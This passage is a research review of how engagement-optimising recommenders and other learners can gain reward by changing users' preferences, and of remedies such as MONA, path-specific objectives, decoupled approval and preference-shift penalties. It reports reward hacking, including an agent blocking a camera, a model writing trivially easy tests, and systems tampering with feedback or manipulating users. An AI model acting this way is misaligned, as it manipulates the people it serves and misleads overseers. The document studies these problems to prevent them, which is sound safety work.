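None of this indicates how often real recommenders tamper with their users, and Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that their environment is far simpler than an industrial one. Finding out is hard partly because, as *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points out, almost all popular platforms keep their recommenders secret, in part to stop people from gaming them, and outside researchers can rarely get access.

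### Simulations with other kinds of users

Kasirzadeh and Evans called for their experiment to be repeated with deep Q-learning, the neural-network version of their algorithm. Sparr (2022) had already tried something similar in a master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, based on their 2021 draft. Sparr gave each simulated user a political belief between −1 (left) and 1 (right) and let the system choose among seven categories of article. A user's belief moves towards articles close to it and away from distant ones, and users who see too little that interests them may leave. Sparr trained three versions of the system and tested them on 1,000 users, alongside a random policy and a hand-written one that samples different categories and then repeats the most successful.

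| Policy | Click rate | Users who left |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.17 | 100% |
| Hand-written | 0.61 | 20% |
| Trained on all clicks | 0.60 | 15% |
| Trained only on clicks on far-left and far-right articles | 0.59 | 18% |
| Trained only on clicks on moderate articles | 0.51 | 23% |

The system rewarded for all clicks shifted users' beliefs only a little on average and did not push them to extremes. It gathered users around one point on the left and one on the right, and avoided far-left and far-right articles. The version rewarded only for clicks on extreme articles began with mildly partisan ones, which made users more engaged and so easier to influence. It then moved on to extreme articles until most users held extreme beliefs. About half of the users who started in the centre quit before the system could make their beliefs extreme.

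Sparr's result probably differs from Kasirzadeh and Evans's because the two simulations use different rules for clicks. In Sparr's simulation, the chance of a click depends on the distance between the article and the user's belief, so a far-right user shown far-right articles clicks about as often as a moderate shown moderate ones. Extreme users therefore don't produce more clicks, and Russell's premise fails. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, users click more once polarised than they ever did before. Sparr's polarising system still had almost the same click rate as the one trained on all clicks, so the outcome might have changed if extreme users had been modestly more likely to click.

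Researchers who build such models also disagree about what polarises people. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) simulates 100 users over 30 steps and assumes that agreeable content reinforces their opinions. In this model, showing users more content they disagree with reduces polarisation but also lowers engagement somewhat, whereas in Kasirzadeh and Evans's feed, showing such content is what causes polarisation. Their centrist cannot be moved, but in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025), neutral populations polarise much more easily than populations already divided into two camps. What a click-maximiser would learn to do to people therefore depends heavily on facts about people that these models assume.

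Fitting the simulated user to records of real behaviour reduces the reliance on invented rules. Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022) did this in *Understanding or Manipulation*, using logs from games published by the Chinese company NetEase. Before making any recommendations, they had each simulated user score every item to record its initial preferences. They then compared a policy that always ranked items by those scores with one trained to maximise clicks using PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The PPO policy raised the click rate from 44% to 55%. Nearly all the clicks under the first policy went to items that users had initially favoured, compared with 57% under PPO. Preferences also moved further from their starting point under PPO, by 0.774 on the researchers' scale compared with 0.650.

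These figures support the idea that clicks and initial preferences can diverge, but they are weaker evidence of long-horizon tampering. Preferences shifted a lot under both policies, and the shift was about a fifth larger under PPO. PPO's reward was the number of clicks on a single list of items, so much of its advantage may have come from arranging each list well, and some of the shift in preferences could be a side effect.

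Another experiment by Zhu and colleagues, using invented users, does involve planning across visits. Users start with a limited amount of time, and high-quality items use up less of it. A planning strategy that estimates the total clicks each topic will bring got fewer clicks than the preference-based policy in the first nine of 20 rounds and more from the tenth onwards. It finished with an average click rate of 0.386, against 0.363 for the preference-based policy, and shifted users' preferences about eight times as far. Zhu and colleagues treat this as manipulation, although the planner gained its clicks by leading users towards better items, and some users might have appreciated that.

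They also trained two neural networks to predict clicks from the combined logs of both strategies. Neither network planned ahead, but the one that used recent clicks came close to the planner's click rate and shifted preferences almost twice as far as the other network. A platform that switched from reinforcement learning to simple click prediction could therefore keep some of its old system's influence on users if it trained the new system on the old one's logs.

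Systems that never plan can change people too. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), reinforcement learning drove simulated preferences towards a single point, and a policy that considered only the next click did the same to a lesser degree. *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) simulates users who are learners themselves. Each user has her own reward and chooses between healthy activities, waiting and social media, partly by habit and partly by planning. The recommender gains a point when she accepts a suggestion, loses one when she refuses, and simply favours whatever has worked recently. Most users for whom the majority of the content was highly addictive ended up using the platform compulsively, while those for whom most of it was less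 addictive gradually left. Having their own goals and choices did not protect the first group from a recommender rewarded only for acceptance.

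## Removing the incentive to influence preferences

If a feed earns more reward by narrowing Ana's taste, its designers could keep modeling her as part of the environment but change the reward. The objective would still count her clicks, except those the feed gained by changing her. The crudest way to do this is to count only the next click. With a horizon of one visit, the feed serves mixed items.

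### Incentives that training hides

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested how reliable this protection is. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is their term for a change in a system's inputs that the system causes, as when a recommender scored on predicting clicks makes its users more predictable. Such shifts can also be good. For example, an effective collision warning makes the collisions it predicts less common.

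They call an incentive *present* when some behaviour would raise the system's performance. The incentive is *revealed* when the training method would lead a system to learn that behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and experience, and *hidden* when it would not. A system *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way, though bad luck or too little data may prevent this. If Ana visits ten times, narrowing her taste raises the total number of clicks, so the incentive is still present when the learner counts one click at a time, but the short horizon hides it.

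Krueger and colleagues built two "unit tests" to find out which training methods keep such incentives hidden. Each test is a tiny problem in which the learner can do well either in the intended way or by changing its own future inputs.

In one test, the learner predicts two random numbers at each step, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers average zero, so zero is the best guess for each. But if the learner guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step and so perfectly predictable. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the present loss and removes σ² from the next one, where σ² is the first number's usual variance. A learner that looked ahead would therefore guess just above 0.5 whenever σ² was above 0.25.

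The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting raises the learner's reward by 0.5 in the present round and lowers it by 1 in the next. A learner that maximises only the present round's reward should always defect, averaging −0.5 per round, although always cooperating would average 0. Cooperation is the unwanted behaviour here because it gives up present reward to improve the learner's future situation, as showing the first outrage item does in Ana's feed.

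Ordinary short-sighted training passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, a tuning method that trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often failed. No single learner looked ahead, but those that happened to cooperate were in a better position when scores were compared, so they scored higher and the method copied them.

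Some failures occurred even when the method compared learners after every step, so the longer time scale of the comparisons doesn't fully explain them. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so cooperators tend to benefit from earlier cooperation. The same correlation can mislead Q-learning even without a population. With a discount factor of zero, Q-learning cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. The learner couldn't see its previous move, so it mostly compared defection after defection, worth −0.5, with cooperation after cooperation, worth 0.

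Platforms may face a similar problem because they also select among systems. Suppose a company runs twenty recommenders for a month, each built to optimize only for the next click and each with its own group of viewers. If the company keeps the one with the most viewing in the final week, it could select one that happened to narrow its viewers' tastes, even though none of the recommenders was optimizing for later viewing.

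Krueger and colleagues propose *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. If a learner gives up reward to improve its situation, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit. For a recommender, this would mean rotating systems among separate groups of users. In the unit tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen in ordinary training. However, with ten learners and a comparison after every step, the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

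Context swapping worked less well in a simulated news recommender, where seeing an article makes users more interested in its topic and users who like what they see come back more often. Population-based training with 20 learners raised accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it also changed users' interests more and changed the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically made up almost the whole audience. Only learners with an accuracy above about 60% caused more change than ordinary learners did at the same accuracy, which suggests that a weak system's good behaviour is poor evidence about a stronger one. Context swapping did not solve the problem, and a later experiment made the reason clearer.

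### Why the horizon is an imperfect control

Even if short-sighted training kept every long-term incentive hidden, a short horizon wouldn't always be the safer choice. Carroll and colleagues identify three ways the horizon affects influence. A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence available, since training that counts only five steps can't teach a system a ten-step campaign of persuasion. It also gives influence more time to make up for any reward lost at first, as in Ana's feed, where narrowing her taste yields a net gain only when the horizon is at least three visits. But a longer horizon can also expose harm that eventually lowers the reward, such as the distrust that clickbait causes.

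They prove a theorem that covers cases like Ana's. Suppose a person has two preference states, and the system can move her from her original state to the other but not back. Suppose also that the system can earn more reward per step in the long run after changing her than it could without changing her, with each step scored by her preferences at the time. Then, if the horizon is long enough, every optimal policy changes her. Ana's feed meets the condition because it can get 0.7 clicks per visit after changing her, compared with 0.5 without changing her. The reward lost at first in changing her affects how long the horizon must be, but the later gains eventually make up for any fixed loss.

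A one-step horizon, which the theorem might suggest using, removes the incentive to influence preferences only if a step is too short for the system to change someone and benefit from the change. The diagram that Everitt and colleagues drew for a feed contains only one decision and still allows the incentive.

### Short horizons with far-sighted approval

Counting only the next step also makes it hard to learn useful plans, such as a course of lessons. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to keep such plans without a long horizon. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, the system picks the action that maximises

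r_I + r_A

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's judgement of how much the action will help later. The overseer must make this judgement without observing what the action leads to. Since training never passes later rewards back to earlier actions, a step in a plan earns credit for its future value only if the overseer expects it to be useful.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues prove that such a system has a control incentive on the present state, reward and approval, but on no later state or reward. An ordinary reinforcement learner has a control incentive on all of them. The system therefore still has a reason to mislead the overseer about the action under review, but no reason to act now to make later approval more likely.

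In one experiment with MONA, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but very easy tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward in training but did better on a separate set of thorough tests. In another experiment, an agent on a small grid had to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it detected the box going in. The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes, while the MONA agent pushed in only one, as intended.

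The protection depends on where the approval comes from. In one task, a model summarised an application and then made a decision. When the researchers replaced the overseer's judgement with the result of letting a frozen model make the decision, the model cheated again. The same would happen with Ana's feed if the approval for each item were an accurate forecast of her later clicks. Pushing would then score 6.5 at the first of ten visits, and the short horizon would make no difference. The overseer has to judge whether an item is good for Ana by something other than her later clicks.

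MONA also doesn't prevent harm within a single step. A chatbot can win approval by flattering someone without planning ahead, and Farquhar, Varma and colleagues give this as an example of what their method can't fix. They don't recommend it for today's systems, because it may reduce performance and developers can still catch most cheating by monitoring. They want it ready for systems whose strategies people can't understand.

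Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested MONA with an overseer that is itself a trained model. In the data released with the original grid experiment, the ordinary learner cheated 91.5% of the time and the MONA agent never did. Heath's best version with learned approval didn't cheat either, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the original MONA agent. It may have behaved safely only because it had learned very little. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly ran each version once. Heath proposes content recommendation as a future test, and identifies the main difficulty as building an approval signal that captures "genuine user value" rather than engagement. The original MONA experiments involve no person whose preferences change, so they support the general method more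 than its use in a recommendation feed.

### Cutting the path through preferences

A short horizon discards all delayed effects, including harmless ones such as a reader's growing loyalty to a good service. A *path-specific objective* can keep the long horizon and discard only the effects on reward that run through the person's preferences.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt designed this approach for delicate state, such as political beliefs, which designers may have no defensible way to rank. The method is meant to ensure that the system gains nothing by altering a reader's beliefs, so designers don't have to decide which beliefs the reader should have.

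In the full diagram, each action affects both the ordinary state s and the delicate state z at the next step. The two states also affect each other, and both affect reward. The method cuts the arrows from actions and from s to later values of z. It keeps the arrows from z to reward, because a feed that didn't depend on Ana's taste would be useless to her. After the cut, no path runs from the system's decision through z to the reward, so by Everitt and colleagues' theorem the system has no instrumental control incentive on z.

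The cut changes only the calculation of the training target, and in the real world recommendations go on affecting people. To see what the calculation does, let a be the action under consideration and ā a default action. Write U(a, Z_ā) for the reward from a if the person's preferences developed as they would have under ā. The full advantage of a over the default then splits into two parts:

U(a, Z_a) − U(ā, Z_ā) = [U(a, Z_ā) − U(ā, Z_ā)] + [U(a, Z_a) − U(a, Z_ā)]

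The left-hand bracket is the effect of the action when preferences develop as they would by default. The right-hand bracket is the extra reward from the change in preferences, which the path-specific objective omits. Since U(ā, Z_ā) is the same whatever the system does, the system maximises U(a, Z_ā).

For Ana's feed, treat a plan for all ten visits as one action and let the default be to serve every time. Always pushing earns 6.5 clicks and always serving earns 5.0, a difference of 1.5. If Ana's taste had stayed broad, always pushing would have earned only 10 × 0.2 = 2.0. The split is therefore

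1.5 = (2.0 − 5.0) + (6.5 − 2.0) = −3.0 + 4.5

Without the 4.5 clicks that come from changing Ana's taste, pushing gets 3.0 fewer clicks than serving. The system therefore serves at every visit and gets 5.0 clicks, which is 1.5 fewer than the platform would get if it didn't protect her taste.

The calculation needs an estimate of how preferences would develop "naturally", and Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest three. A *policy baseline*, which they consider the most principled choice, simulates the person's preferences under a default policy that the designers trust, but it requires a good simulator. A *state baseline* uses a rule for how preferences usually develop, whatever the system does. A *fixed-state baseline* assumes that preferences don't change. The estimate must not depend, even indirectly, on the action that the system is choosing, or the incentive returns.

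The results depend heavily on the default policy, because "natural" preferences are those that develop under a policy somebody has judged acceptable. If the designers of Ana's feed chose as the default an old feed that always pushed outrage, the simulated Ana would have a narrow taste from the second visit on. A plan made at the start would then push outrage from the second visit, as if Ana's taste had already narrowed.

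The system can still adapt when someone changes for other reasons. Suppose Ana's taste narrows after her fifth visit because of something she reads on another site. If the system applies the fixed-state baseline to her current taste at each decision, it detects the change and switches to outrage items, which get 0.7 clicks per visit. It gets a total of 5 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.7 = 6.0 clicks. If its reward instead came from a model of her taste frozen at the first visit, it would keep showing mixed items and get only 4.0.

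Ana might prefer the system that doesn't adapt if she would rather have kept her broad taste. But a feed with an incentive to preserve her taste would also resist changes she made for good reasons. Krueger and colleagues distinguish this kind of system from one with no incentive either way, and often prefer the second, so that good arguments and evidence can still change people's minds.

### Frozen models and decoupled approval

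Everitt and colleagues propose a simple relative of the path-specific objective, in which a recommender is rewarded for the clicks that a frozen model of the user predicts. The recommender still has an incentive to find posts that suit the user, since these raise predicted clicks, but changing her opinions does not increase its reward. This amounts to a fixed-state baseline that uses the preferences recorded when the model was trained.

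Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own. The model must predict the clicks of the *original* user, whose preferences the recommendations haven't changed. If it learned from sequences of posts, it might predict that a third outrage item in a row will do well, because readers who had seen two were already changing. The recommender would then gain predicted clicks by showing the same sequence that narrows a real reader's taste. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) gives the more general warning that an incentive to control one variable can produce the same decisions as an incentive to control another.

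Even a perfect model of the original user doesn't guarantee that she will stay the same. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. A system that maximised his original preferences would encourage him to become one, which would make him wish he weren't. Under Everitt and colleagues' definition, the system has no incentive to control his preferences, because it gains nothing from his later dislike of the life. Carroll and colleagues use a broader definition, under which an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes preferences develop differently from how they would have without the system, and the frozen objective meets that condition.

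*Decoupled approval* is a training method for systems that learn from a person's ratings. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) gives the hypothetical example of an assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied she is, and could learn to change her so that she gives higher ratings. With decoupled approval, the assistant draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, asks the user to rate the other, and learns only from that rating.

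Suppose that the action it carries out puts her in a generous mood, which adds c points to any rating she gives. Let δ(k) be her honest rating of the other action, k, and let ∇log π(k) be the adjustment to the policy that makes k more likely. The average update is

E[(δ(k) + c) · ∇log π(k)] = E[δ(k) · ∇log π(k)] + E[c] · E[∇log π(k)]

The two terms on the right separate because the assistant drew the actions independently. The last factor is zero, since an adjustment that makes one action more likely makes the others less likely by the same total amount. On average, then, her generous mood doesn't affect what the assistant learns. In experiments in a simulated 3D environment, standard algorithms learned to tamper with their feedback, while the decoupled versions avoided tampering and still performed their task well.

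The proof requires influence to shift all ratings equally, but a change of taste shifts them by different amounts. When Ana's taste narrows, her chance of clicking rises by 0.5 for outrage items and falls by 0.2 for mixed items. Suppose that her ratings match those chances, and that her taste becomes broad again before each new round. If the system pushes with probability p, outrage items get an average rating of 0.2 + 0.5p and mixed items get 0.5 − 0.2p. Outrage items get the higher average once p is above 3/7, or about 43%, so a system that began by pushing half the time would learn to push more. Decoupling therefore doesn't protect against influence that gives users a taste for what the system was already offering, though it does protect against influence that makes them easier to please in general.

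Farquhar, Carey and Everitt interpret decoupled approval as a policy baseline whose default is the system's own current policy, sampled a second time. This helps explain why decoupled approval works poorly in Ana's case, since a policy that already pushes outrage is a poor standard for what her taste would naturally be.

### Two experiments with path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt first tried their objective on a problem small enough to check by hand. An agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person is standing on the short path beside a river. The person's position is the delicate state.

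| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | Reward 1, task ends | Reward 1, task ends |
| Take the short path | Nothing happens | Reward 10, task ends |
| Barge | Person falls in, reward 0 | – |

An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path for a reward of 10. The path-specific agent calculates its rewards as if the person will stay on the path. On that assumption the short path yields no reward, so the agent takes the long one and gets a reward of 1.

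They also tested an agent that took a random action 10% of the time. It sometimes knocked the person into the river by accident and then deliberately took the short path. Its average reward rose to 1.43. When they scored it with a penalty of 11 for barging, which it had not seen in training, it averaged 0.9, while the ordinary agent scored −1.

Taking advantage of accidents would be more troubling in Ana's feed. Suppose the feed chooses at random on 10% of visits, and half of those choices are pushes. The chance that a random push has narrowed her taste by her tenth visit is 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%. Once her taste has narrowed, a system that adapts to her current taste would push outrage even when it isn't choosing at random. It would end up doing this to more than a third of readers like Ana, even though it would have no incentive to narrow anyone's taste.

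Their other experiment used Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. They treated users' interests as delicate and their loyalty as ordinary state, because they thought a recommender may try to build loyalty through good service but should not try to change what people like. Population-based training again selected among the recommenders, but now scored them as if users' interests had developed according to one of the baselines. The fixed-state version used users' starting interests, and the policy version used the interests they would have had under random recommendations. The state version assumed that each user's favourite topic became slightly more appealing at every step.

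Across 100 runs with different random seeds, all three versions reduced the drift in users' interests by similar amounts, with the policy baseline doing slightly better. Accuracy barely fell. Loyalty changed about as much as before, as intended, and the extra calculations added less than 15% to training time.

Context swapping, which moves recommenders between groups of users, reduced drift early on but eventually led to more. It slowed the recommenders' learning at first and later made them more accurate. In this simulation, an accurate recommender repeatedly shows people their favourite topics, which strengthens their interest in them. Removing the reward for changing people therefore did little good once the recommenders had become more accurate.

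### When ordinary service changes people

Users' interests also drifted under random recommendations. The path-specific systems caused less drift than ordinary ones, but they couldn't eliminate it, because the simulated users become more interested in whatever they see.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt therefore add a safety condition called *stability*, which requires that side effects on the delicate state be unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable state to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. If people's political beliefs are like this, removing the incentive to manipulate them may be enough. They suggest that such beliefs might be fairly stable, since most people can think critically even when others pull them in many directions, but they don't test this. Researchers can disprove stability by finding ordinary behaviour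 that leads to a bad result, but proving it is much harder.

A small change to Ana's feed shows what happens without stability. Suppose she clicks on outrage items with probability 0.6 instead of 0.2 while her taste is still broad. On the first visit, pushing is now more likely to get a click than serving (0.6 against 0.5). A system that counts only the next click will therefore push, and so will one with a path-specific objective that assumes her taste stays broad. Her taste narrows exactly as it would under a system that aimed to narrow it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt describe a similar possibility, in which the content that most interests someone, given their current view of the world, would also radicalise them.

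In practice, no experiment can measure the path-specific effect directly beyond a single step, because it would require a person whose browsing history came from one recommendation and whose taste came from another. Designers therefore need a simulation or further assumptions about how people change. They must also observe preferences at least partly, which is difficult for beliefs, and decide which parts of a person count as delicate. A tutoring system could treat a student's skill at algebra as ordinary state and earn credit for improving it, while treating her political views as delicate. It is less clear how a music service should classify a listener's growing love of jazz. If the service treats it as delicate, it gets no credit for helping her find music she is glad to have discovered.

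If the feed's designers want Ana's taste to stay broad even when outrage items attract her from the start, they have to measure how the feed is changing her taste and penalize the feed for that change.

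## Modelling preference change and limiting it

Any item in a feed, even one picked at random, can change its reader a little. Some researchers conclude that designers cannot avoid influencing people, so they should predict the influence and limit it. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) recommends this approach over short-sighted training, which gives up useful capabilities and can still shift preferences. Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan, Stuart Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell set out the full method a year later in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*.

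The method still models the user as part of the environment. It penalizes the system for changes in her preferences that look unsafe, whereas a path-specific objective stops rewarding the system for changes in her preferences.

### Predicting what a new recommender would do

Before it releases a new recommender, a platform has only records of what older recommenders showed people and what they chose. The researchers train a neural network on such records. From a user's history, the network estimates her present preferences u, as a set of probabilities over possible tastes. A fixed formula called the *choice model* then turns the estimate into a prediction of what she will pick from the next list of items s:

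P(next choice is x) = Σ_u P(x | u, s) · P(u | history)

Training adjusts the network until the predicted choices match the recorded ones. The data don't include people's actual preferences, so the network learns estimates of them that explain the choices when fed through the choice model.

To test a new recommender, the researchers use it to pick a list for a simulated user, then draw her choice from the prediction, add both the list and the choice to her history, and repeat. They average many runs to forecast how preferences would develop. For users whom earlier recommenders have already changed, they use a variant that infers their tastes on arrival from their later behaviour, then simulates their whole time on the platform with a different recommender.

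The forecasts are least reliable for a recommender that treats people in a new way, which is also where they matter most, because it produces histories unlike any in the records. Records from many different recommenders reduce this problem.

### Safe shifts

The researchers name a few changes in preference that they are fairly willing to trust, which they call "safe shifts", and treat large departures from these as suspect. They don't try to define which changes are good. One safe shift is no change at all. Another is the user's "natural preference shift", the change she would undergo if the recommender picked items at random. Ideally, they would use how her tastes would develop if she could see and weigh everything on offer, but nobody can collect that data.

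They measure a departure by comparing how much the user values the items she chose with how much she would have valued them after a safe shift:

D = Σ E[value of x_t under her actual preferences − value of x_t under her safe preferences]

In Ana's feed, clicks measure value and her original broad taste is treated as the safe one. D for pushing at all ten visits is then 4.5 clicks, which are the clicks that a path-specific objective leaves out.

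For training, the researchers score each chosen item by the user's current preferences, by her initial preferences, and by the preferences she would have had with the random recommender, then add the three scores. If Ana's feed used only her current and initial preferences, pushing would score 6.5 + 2.0 = 8.5 and serving mixed items would score 5.0 + 5.0 = 10, so the feed would serve mixed items.

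Adding the random recommender would undo this. A feed that chose at random between mixed and outrage items would have a probability of 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%, of narrowing Ana's taste by her fifth visit. Her "natural" self would therefore soon prefer outrage. When that self's preferences are included in the scoring, pushing at every visit gets 14.5 in total and serving gets 13.4. A random feed is a sensible baseline only if people can sample the catalogue at random without harm.

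### The test on simulated users

Nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly, so the researchers tested the method on simulated users. Each user's taste is a direction on a circle, initially near 130 degrees. Users drift towards tastes that they expect the recommender to satisfy, a rule adapted from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences. Users with tastes near 80 or 270 degrees also choose more predictably, which builds in Russell's premise that predictable users bring more engagement.

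The researchers trained recommenders with short and long horizons, with and without the two extra scores. The figures below come from training and evaluation with full access to the simulated users' true preferences.

| Recommender | Score by current preferences | Score by initial preferences | Score by preferences under random recommender | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
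| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short horizon, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-horizon one by recommending items that users would, on average, have found worthless given their original preferences. With the penalty, it chose items that they would have valued highly given those preferences. The penalty reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, a fall of about 30%, which the paper describes as slight but few platforms would accept willingly. This loss of engagement is more informative than the penalised system's total, which was bound to be good because the system was trained on the same three scores.

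A platform would have to train and evaluate with the learned model of its users instead. When the researchers did this, the penalised long-horizon system scored 15.52 with the true simulated users and the unpenalised one scored 3.36. Under the learned model, the unpenalised system scored 7.17, more than double its true score. The learned model still ranked the two systems correctly, so it could help a platform choose between recommenders, but it would be unreliable for judging whether a particular recommender was harmless.

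### How large a penalty Ana needs

A simpler penalty charges the feed directly for the change in Ana. Take her no-action baseline to be a broad taste, and charge λ clicks for each visit at which her taste has left it. If the feed starts pushing when n visits remain after the first push, its gain over always serving is

−0.3 + n(0.2 − λ)

With ten visits, pushing from the start gives n = 9 and a gain of 1.5 − 9λ, which is positive only if λ is below 1/6. Starting later makes n smaller and pushing even less worthwhile. The feed therefore pushes from the first visit if λ is below 1/6 and never pushes if λ is above it. A penalty slightly too small doesn't protect Ana. At λ = 0.16, the feed gains 1.5 clicks for a total penalty of 1.44, so her taste narrows as early as it would have with no penalty.

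The threshold for H visits is 0.2 − 0.3/(H − 1), so a penalty of 0.18 works for ten visits but fails if the designers lengthen the horizon to seventeen or more. The threshold also varies between people. For a reader who clicks on outrage items 80% of the time once her taste has narrowed, the penalty would have to exceed 0.27. The people whom it is most profitable to change need the largest penalty, so a platform that set λ for its average reader would not protect them.

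Directly penalising changes to Ana's taste helps in the case that defeats path-specific objectives, where she clicks on outrage items with probability 0.6 even while her taste is broad. With a penalty above 0.2, the feed serves mixed items until her last visit. It then serves outrage items, because there is no later visit at which the change would be penalised. Designers would also need to penalise the state the feed leaves her in after that visit.

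### Rewards that change with the person

A penalty needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline is partly a choice about which of a person's possible selves should count. Carroll and colleagues built a formalism for this question, the *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*. It has a set of ordinary states S, a set of preference states Θ, a set of actions A, a transition rule

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

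that governs both kinds of state together, and a separate reward function R_θ for every θ in Θ.

An engineer could get some of this by adding θ to the state of an ordinary decision process, but each action would then have only one reward, most naturally the one given by the person's preferences at that moment. With a family of reward functions, we can use the person's preferences in any condition to evaluate any action, including actions taken when she is in a different condition. For example, she can have firm views when sober about what a shopping assistant should sell her when she is drunk.

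Carroll and colleagues call a process *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best according to all the preference states a person could reach. Their main example is a system that can show a viewer conspiracy theories. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original state.

| Who judges | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
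| His original self | 10 | −100 |
| His converted self | −100 | 100 |

If the viewer's preferences at each step determine that step's reward, showing him conspiracy theories throughout earns −100 + 100(H − 1) over H steps, and doing nothing earns 10H. Conversion therefore earns more reward when H is at least 3. If his final preferences determine the reward for every step, conversion earns more even when H is 1, because the converted viewer gives his own conversion 100. If his initial preferences determine it, the system leaves him alone. However, a system that met him when he was already a conspiracy theorist would keep him one, and would reconvert him if he recovered. The same rewards could describe a fitness app nudging a tired user to exercise, so the rewards alone don't determine whether the influence is legitimate.

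The example of Parfit's reluctant poet gives different results. His initial self would want the system to make him a poet, but a system optimizing real-time reward leaves him alone, since he would dislike the life at every later step. A system optimizing final reward encourages him to write until the last step and then stops, so that his old ambition returns in time for him to approve of his years as a poet.

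Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment in this way:

| Objective | Who judges each action | Conspiracy viewer | Reluctant poet | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The self at that moment | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Pays for making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The self at the end | Converts him | Makes him a poet until the last step | Ignores every earlier self |
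| Initial reward | The self at the start | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Locks in old preferences and can make later selves miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The selves he would have had under no action | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Gives up on improving on the natural course, and can still cause harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The self at that moment, but preferences must develop as under no action | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | May permit little besides inaction |
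| Myopic reward | The present self, for one step only | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Loses useful plans and still allows one-step influence |
| Privileged reward | One self that the designers select | Depends on the self selected | Depends on the self selected | Requires a value judgement, and can lead away from the selected self |
| ParetoUD | Every reachable self, compared with no action | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |

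A notion that works for one reader can fail for another. Initial reward protects Ana's broad taste, but suppose Ben loses trust in a feed after one piece of clickbait. If trust is part of his preference state, a system using initial reward scores every item as if he still trusted the feed. It predicts 0.8 clicks from each piece of clickbait, or 8 over ten visits, but gets 3.5. Natural shifts reward has the same problem if doing nothing means serving solid items, because Ben would then never have seen clickbait and would still trust the feed.

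Maximizing real-time reward can even favor an action that all of a person's selves oppose. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, one self gives inaction 5 and influence 0, while the other gives them 25 and 20. Both selves prefer inaction, but the second gives both options higher scores, so over two or more steps, influencing the person to become that self yields more total reward. Real-time reward treats the two sets of scores as if they were on a common scale, though nothing in the scores justifies this.

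### Why unanimity leads to inaction

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. They call a policy *unambiguously desirable* if every reachable self expects to do at least as well under it as under inaction:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction), for every θ in Θ

Among the policies that pass, ParetoUD selects one that is *Pareto efficient*, meaning no other passing policy is better for one self without being worse for another. This allows influence that all of a person's selves would welcome, without requiring anyone to decide which self is the real one.

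Inaction always passes because it cannot do worse than itself, and often nothing else passes. In the conspiracy example, the viewer's original self loses 110 points each time the system shows him a theory, so he vetoes every departure from doing nothing. More reachable selves mean more vetoes, including some from selves that would exist only if the system created them. If the system could also show a documentary debunking the theories, the viewer's original self might enjoy it, but his converted self could block it.

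The criterion also favours whatever counts as inaction. If Ana's feed serves mixed items by default, it can only serve, because her broad self loses 0.3 clicks for every push. If the default is instead an old feed that always pushed outrage, the feed can only push, because her narrow self loses 0.4 clicks for every mixed item. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action meets the criterion, designers should ask whether to build the system at all. That advice is reasonable for a new product but less helpful for replacing a bad one.

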